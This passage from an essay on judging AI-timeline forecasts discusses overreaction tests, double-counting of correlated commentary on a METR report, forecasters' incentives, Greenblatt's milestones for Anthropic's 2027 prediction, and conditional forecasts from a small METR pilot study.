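On average, her squared changes match the fall in her uncertainty, but a quarter of the time she will still look like someone who overreacts. A single series of forecasts therefore can't prove that a forecaster overreacts. Greenblatt's probability for the automation of AI research by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and then to nearly 30%. His squared changes add up to about 0.03, while his uncertainty rose by about 0.02. This also looks like overreaction, but it doesn't prove that he overreacted.

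The AI Futures Project's record can't be tested even this far. The test requires repeated probabilities for one fixed event, and the group has mostly published median dates for changing milestones. It could fix this by publishing a quarterly probability that a SAR will exist by the end of 2028. Pooling many forecasters' answers to that question would help less than it seems to, because a single report can move all of them at once. A fair test of AI forecasters therefore needs many unrelated questions.

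Studies of other topics suggest that people overreact. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a national survey of wage expectations and found that the average movement was about five times the average fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If the same holds for AI, observers will overreact to most releases, whose likelihood ratios are close to 1, and may react too little to an informative one. Whether METR's report was that informative depends largely on evidence that METR could not publish.

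### One report, many voices

METR's report came out on November 5. Cotra published her response the next day, Mowshowitz on November 9 and the AI Futures Project on November 10. A reader who followed all of them saw four alarming documents in six days, but the three responses rested mainly on METR's report.

Observers can become very confident on little evidence if they count it several times. If a report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the fast scenario, someone who gave that scenario a 20% probability should raise it to 43%. If she also counts two responses to the report as independent evidence of the same strength, she multiplies her odds by 27 and ends at 87%.

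The responses do add new arguments, such as Cotra's that doubling the pace of overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. But these forecasters also influence each other directly. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft. When several of them agree, an outsider should ask what each thought before they talked. Outsiders can partly do this for the AI Futures Project, which publishes its models' results separately from its members' overall judgements.

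The same evidence can also reach observers at different times. Mowshowitz changed his mind only a little in November because he had already taken seriously months of warnings about rapid progress from people inside the companies. He told readers who were making large changes to their views that this was probably wise but showed an earlier mistake. On this view, METR's report partly confirmed the evidence behind the insiders' warnings, so people who had believed those warnings should change their views less than people who had ignored them. In April the AI Futures Project had itself given a little weight to company researchers who expected AI to automate research soon.

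Incentives affect what people publish. Anthropic was selling shares to the public in November, and evidence of rapid progress attracts investors. But its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold, so it also has a reason to prefer an estimate just below that. The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario set in 2027, and its November post called for a pause in frontier development, so an early date helps both its reputation and its proposal. Yet it published later dates throughout 2025, even though they invited ridicule. Critics who have long predicted a plateau also have reputations to protect, and a disappointing release is useful to anyone who opposes regulation. These incentives don't refute anyone's claims, but readers can use them to decide which errors to look for first.

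### Predictions with dates and numbers

The simplest protection is for observers to state in advance what numerical result would change their minds. In the spring of 2025, a reader asked Kokotajlo whether new models had affected his median. He replied that it would be clear by summer whether time horizons were growing faster, and that if they were, his dates would move earlier. By August, Greenblatt's estimates showed faster growth than in 2024, but Kokotajlo's median had moved later. He could reasonably say that the change was too small to matter, but because he had not said how large it had to be, outsiders cannot tell whether he kept to his rule.

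He and his colleagues were more specific a year later. In the forum discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of them listed findings that would move their predicted dates earlier: a METR trend that was very obviously faster than exponential, a solid trend in coding uplift, or AI coding revenue on course to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. The group added uplift and revenue to its model in August, so it had at least named these measures before using them.

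What a prediction measures matters as much as whether it comes true on time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI might write essentially all code by about March 2026. In July, Wiblin gave Anthropic's own figure as 80%, so the prediction was late. Even if it had come true on time, it would have been little evidence of how much AI speeds up work. In 2025 AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster.

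### Milestones along the way

A forecast about 2027 is more useful if events in 2026 could show it to be wrong. Anthropic had predicted that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, but it had said little about what should happen before then, apart from Amodei's remarks about code. Greenblatt filled in the intermediate steps in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* by assuming that such an AI would finish training in March 2027 and working backwards, using the order of events in AI 2027 compressed into 60% of the time. He also proposed, as a rough conversion, that the engineering tasks AI can do inside a company are half as long as its time horizon on METR's tests.

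The last two columns of the table compare his milestones with later evidence.

| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes | Speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff | Task length by Greenblatt's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day | 4 times (April) | 6 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | – | No reliable estimate |
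| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months | 12 times (autumn) | 20 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

By the staff's own estimates, progress is well ahead of even this very fast timeline. A commentator whom wunan quoted had noticed the same thing with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, and suspected that the reports were inflated. Measured by task length, however, progress was nearly on schedule in March and far behind by September. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, 25 times the 20 hours in the table. Closing that gap would take 4.6 doublings, or about 17 months at the recent rate.

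Task length deserves more weight than the staff estimates, because METR measures it with tests and the estimates are self-reports. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model and Anthropic may have a stronger model that outsiders can't see. Greenblatt's timeline has AI fully automating research engineering in December, but no public evidence suggests that this has happened.

The milestones also show that Greenblatt was too cautious. His own extrapolation gave a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on METR's tests at the end of 2026, but GPT-6 Astra passed that in September. Actual progress has fallen between his forecast and the timeline he built for Anthropic, though much closer to his forecast. A believer in the fast scenario and a sceptic could each have claimed to be right by looking only at the other's error.

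Milestones are weaker when a critic writes them for someone else. Anthropic never agreed to these, and could respond to a miss by saying that it expected a late breakthrough. Greenblatt therefore also set a final deadline, counting the forecast as failed if AI obviously lacks the predicted abilities at the start of July 2027. He adds that even then, people shouldn't conclude too much from a single miss, because forecasts made with 50% confidence should fail half the time.

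### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

Forecasters can also make conditional forecasts, saying how probable an event is now and how probable they would consider it if a particular result came in. This commits them in advance to how much the result should change their estimate.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study that tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. Growth in effective compute between two models is the factor by which the older model's computing power would have to increase to match the newer model using the old algorithms. A threefold acceleration meant as much growth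 in some two-year period as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take about a day. Many members already expected this to happen by 2027, and one pointed out that companies would end up training for the test even if they didn't intend to.

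For the superforecasters, success on month-long projects has an implied likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while for the experts it is barely above 1. Such success would therefore bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change theirs. A different result would move the experts, who would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical even then.

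These answers also imply how far a forecast should fall if AI fails. If a superforecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will succeed on the month-long projects, and success would raise her forecast from 8% to 18%, she must lower it to about 4% if AI fails.

The percentages are unreliable because the study had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The study is more useful for judging which news should change our minds. By the end of 2025, AI had already passed the human expert's score on RE-Bench, but by the participants' reasoning, that should have changed few minds about a threefold acceleration. Open-ended research is a more informative test, and the researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial rejected the agents' work. If a model could produce work those researchers accepted, on projects that take people a month, that would justify a larger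 change of mind than another record on tasks that take a day.
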